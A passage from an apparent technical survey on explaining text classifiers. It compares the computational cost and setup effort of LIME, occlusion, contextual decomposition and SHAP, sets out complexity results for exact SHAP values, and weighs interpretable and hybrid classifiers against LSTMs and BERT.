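| Occlusion, every word | about 160 | about 25,600 |
| Contextual decomposition, every word | about 160 | about 25,600 |
| Contextual decomposition, every phrase | about 12,900 | about 2.1 million |
| LIME, 5,000 altered versions | 5,000 | up to 800,000 |

The figures for the middle rows follow from the complexities Arras and colleagues give for each method. Relevance propagation takes twice as many steps as there are words. Occlusion and contextual decomposition need a full run for each word, so the number of steps grows with the square of the length. With either method, scoring every word of a 160-word review takes 16 times as many steps as scoring every word of a 40-word one. This probably explains why Murdoch and colleagues restricted their Yelp explanations to texts of at most 40 words "for computational reasons".

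LIME's computation grows only in proportion to the text's length, because the number of versions is fixed, but occlusion still takes less computation for any text under 5,000 words. The 800,000 steps apply if LIME replaces removed words with a placeholder. If it deletes them, the versions are about half as long on average. In an LSTM the size of the film-review network, one step takes about 314,000 multiplications, so 800,000 steps take roughly 250 billion. A linear classifier multiplies each word's value by its weight once, which it already does to make the prediction.

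Waiting times also depend on the hardware. An LSTM must process the words of one text in order, but the 5,000 versions are independent, so a graphics processor can handle many at once. Ribeiro and colleagues did not time an LSTM, but they report two other measurements for LIME with 5,000 samples. Explaining a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop, without parallel computing. Explaining one by Inception, a large image classifier, took around ten minutes, or about 0.12 seconds per run.

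Building a global picture of a model from local explanations can take a long time, even at three seconds per explanation. At that speed, explaining all 38,000 Yelp test reviews would take about 32 hours, and at ten minutes each it would take nearly nine months. In *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025) name scalability as one of the main obstacles to explanation methods in industry and note that many organisations have been unable to offer users explanations without long delays.

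In the medical device study, a slower model also takes longer to explain, because LIME runs the model on thousands of altered versions of a description. If the SVM needed 82.87 seconds for 1,000 devices, it would need about seven minutes for 5,000 altered versions of a single description, not counting the BERT run that each version also requires. Logistic regression would need a tenth of a second for the same number of versions. DeepSeek, which Han and colleagues also explained with LIME, would need over five hours if it takes almost four seconds per description.

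### Human effort

Setting up an explanation method can take more effort than running it. Murdoch and colleagues compared contextual decomposition with integrated gradients, which requires a neutral text as a starting point. To get reasonable scores from integrated gradients, they needed "extended experimentation" and had to write to the method's creators about the neutral text and the scaling. They used a row of full stops as the neutral text and divided each review's scores by their standard deviation, a step they had not found in earlier publications. Numerical problems still made the scores unusable for about 6 percent of the Yelp samples, which they excluded.

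These were specialists writing a paper about explaining LSTMs, but a hospital or regulator would probably use the first setting that produced sensible-looking highlights. That would favour plausible explanations over faithful ones.

Readable models also require effort. Someone has to notice that "host" should not be evidence about religion, or work out which weights to distrust because their features are correlated. Unlike choosing a neutral text for integrated gradients, which teaches nothing about reviews, this work helps people understand the data and can reveal faults that would affect any classifier trained on it.

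### When exact SHAP values are out of reach

SHAP is an attractive way to explain an LSTM because it defines a single correct score for each word, once the user has decided how to represent a missing word. Complexity theory shows that computing this score exactly is easy for some models and probably hopeless for others. With $n$ words in the text, the score of word $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

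where $S$ ranges over all sets of the other words and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the words in $S$ are known. Computing this directly requires the output for every possible set of words. There are about a million sets for a 20-word sentence, which is feasible, but about $10^{48}$ for a 160-word review.

A linear score allows a shortcut. Adding feature $i$ changes the score by the same amount whatever else is present, so all the differences in the sum are equal and

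$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the value that stands in for a missing feature, such as its average. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, prove that exact values for linear regression take only polynomial time in two common variants of SHAP. One replaces missing features with fixed values, and the other draws the replacements at random without regard to the features that remain. In a third variant, the replacements must fit the remaining features, and the problem can become intractable even for a linear model.

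The shortcut also fails for the probability that a logistic regression produces. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, prove that computing exact SHAP values for it is #P-hard, even if all features are independent. This means that a fast algorithm would also solve a large family of counting problems for which nobody knows one. Their argument starts from the fact that the SHAP values of a prediction add up to

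$$\sum_i \phi_i = F(x) - E[F]$$

the model's output for this text minus its average output. Anyone who could compute the SHAP values quickly could therefore also compute the average quickly. For a linear score, that average is simply the score of the average text. The sigmoid function destroys this equality, and no general method is known that avoids going through an enormous number of combinations. In practice the remedy is simple: explain the log-odds, which are linear, instead of the probability.

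Recurrent models are not all hard, either. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2024), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions*, study weighted automata, which are equivalent to a kind of recurrent network without nonlinear functions. Such a model multiplies its memory by a fixed matrix for each word it reads:

$$f(w_1 \dots w_T) = \alpha^\top A_{w_1} A_{w_2} \cdots A_{w_T}\, \beta$$

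Exact SHAP values for weighted automata can provably be computed in polynomial time if each word in the data depends only on the word before it. A weighted automaton can handle phrases such as "not bad". It could keep three numbers in memory: a constant 1, a sign for the next word and a running total. "Not" sets the sign to −1, "bad" subtracts the sign from the total, and every word except "not" resets the sign to 1. These updates are all linear, so a weighted automaton can perform them. Sensitivity to word order therefore does not by itself make exact SHAP values intractable.

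Nonlinear functions make exact SHAP values hard to compute. Marzouk and colleagues show that computing them is NP-hard, even if the words are independent, for recurrent networks that set negative memory entries to zero (the ReLU function) and output a yes-or-no label. Their proof also uses the sum of the values, which would reveal whether the network outputs "yes" for at least one text of a given length. Answering that question would solve the closest string problem, a known NP-hard problem of finding a string that differs from each string on a list in at most $k$ positions.

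The theorem does not mention LSTMs, which use sigmoid and tanh functions. They are unlikely to be easier to explain, since the same paper gives hardness results for feed-forward networks with sigmoid functions, and *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) proves #P-hardness for networks with binary values and a single hidden layer.

These results describe the worst case and rule out only a fast exact method that works for every network. They do not show how well an approximation can do on an ordinary review. The usual approximations, such as KernelSHAP, have no formal guarantee, so a user cannot tell how far a published score is from the exact one. *Verified SHAP* (2026) calculates provable bounds on the exact values for neural networks.

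### Explaining a deep model or choosing a readable one

In a 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models...*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known argument against explaining opaque models. She argues that these models often lead to unreliable outcomes in high-stakes decisions, and that people should use interpretable models from the start. Garouani and colleagues describe the resulting debate as one between those who believe that greater accuracy generally means less interpretability and those who believe that this trade-off is uncommon in practice.

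One argument for readable models is that methods such as LIME give explanations that hold only near one text and can change after a small rewording. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model. A user who receives a wrong explanation usually cannot tell that it is wrong. A linear classifier avoids this problem because the weights that explain its decision are the same ones it uses to make it.

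The results on the hotel reviews and the topic datasets support Rudin's position. An LSTM gained about two points on the hotel reviews, and without pretrained word vectors it did worse than TF-IDF on most of the topic datasets. A court or regulator would have little reason to accept estimated reasons for such a small improvement.

Results on film reviews support the view that accuracy sometimes requires the deeper model. BERT labelled 92.2 percent of film sentences correctly, compared with 80.8 percent for the linear SVM. A classifier that adds up the weights of single words can give a perfectly faithful explanation of why it mistook "not bad" for criticism, but the reviewer would prefer the right label. When searching patients' messages for reports of side effects, missing an extra tenth of those reports could do more harm than an imperfect explanation.

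Rudin's argument seems stronger against LSTMs than against deep models in general. An LSTM lacks the readable weights of a linear classifier but provides only part of the accuracy gain that a transformer offers. Today the choice is usually between a linear classifier and a transformer, and an LSTM is attractive mainly where computing power is too limited for a transformer.

There are also options between a readable classifier and a purely deep model. Garouani and colleagues recommend hybrids that build known rules into a neural network during training, so that designers have some control over what it learns. Other researchers keep the readable classifier and use a deep model to improve its inputs.

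### Simple classifiers with features from language models

The last row of the star-rating table shows a basic example of such a hybrid. Atrey and colleagues gave logistic regression BERT's predicted rating as an additional feature, and its accuracy rose to between 54 and 59 percent, about the same as BERT alone in three categories and three points higher for office products. The word weights remain readable, but much of the decision now depends on BERT's rating, which nobody can explain.

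Gao and colleagues use a classifier that leaves less of the decision hidden. It is a Tsetlin machine, which learns rules such as "basketball and winning and team and Olympic" that then vote on the topic. On its own, it scored about the same as TF-IDF. They then used BERT to sort news articles into 200 groups, had the machine learn typical words for each group, and added those words to the texts. With the added words, the machine came within 1.1 points of BERT-large on all five datasets and beat it on one. The rules consist entirely of ordinary words, but some of those words were not in the original text. They were added because BERT put the text in a particular group, and the rules do not show why BERT chose that group.

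*Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* goes further and has a language model write the features. Claude Haiku 4.5 proposes ten yes-or-no questions about the texts and answers them for each one, and logistic regression learns a weight for each answer. The system then shows the language model which texts it got wrong and which questions were useless, and asks for better ones. The tests used only 500 examples per task:

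| Task | TF-IDF | Ten written features | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topic (4 classes) | 80.0% | 81.3% | 89.7% |
| Emotion in online comments (7 classes) | 31.3% | 41.0% | 38.7% |
| Credit risk (2 classes) | 62.3% | 69.0% | 50.7% |

The test sets contained about 100 examples each, so the 2.3-point lead over the language model on emotions amounts to two or three comments. The small samples also put TF-IDF at a disadvantage, because it has to learn a weight for every word. On the same news collection, Gao and colleagues list 89.6 percent for TF-IDF, presumably trained on far more data. This equals the language model's result here.

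The written features can express more than single words. One of the ten questions for the emotion task is whether a comment contains a negation followed by a positive word, such as "not great" or "not nice". The interaction between the two words therefore has its own weight, which a reader can look up in the list. With an LSTM, researchers needed contextual decomposition or a similar method to estimate the same effect.

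The readable weights also helped to expose a failure in the language model. When used alone on the credit task, the model labelled 81 percent of applicants as risky, though only half were. Its accuracy of 50.7 percent could have been mistaken for evidence that the task was hard. The ten-feature classifier made balanced predictions, and a credit officer could check each of its questions against the applicant's file.

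Finding the questions took about 5,000 calls to the language model for each task, and every new text needs one more call. A prediction therefore takes far more computation than with TF-IDF, though explaining it adds none. According to the paper, the language model can also answer a question wrongly, in which case the explanation is clear but the decision is based on a false fact. A reader can easily check for such an error by looking for the negation in the comment, but can't tell from a review whether the 93rd entry of an LSTM's hidden state is correct.
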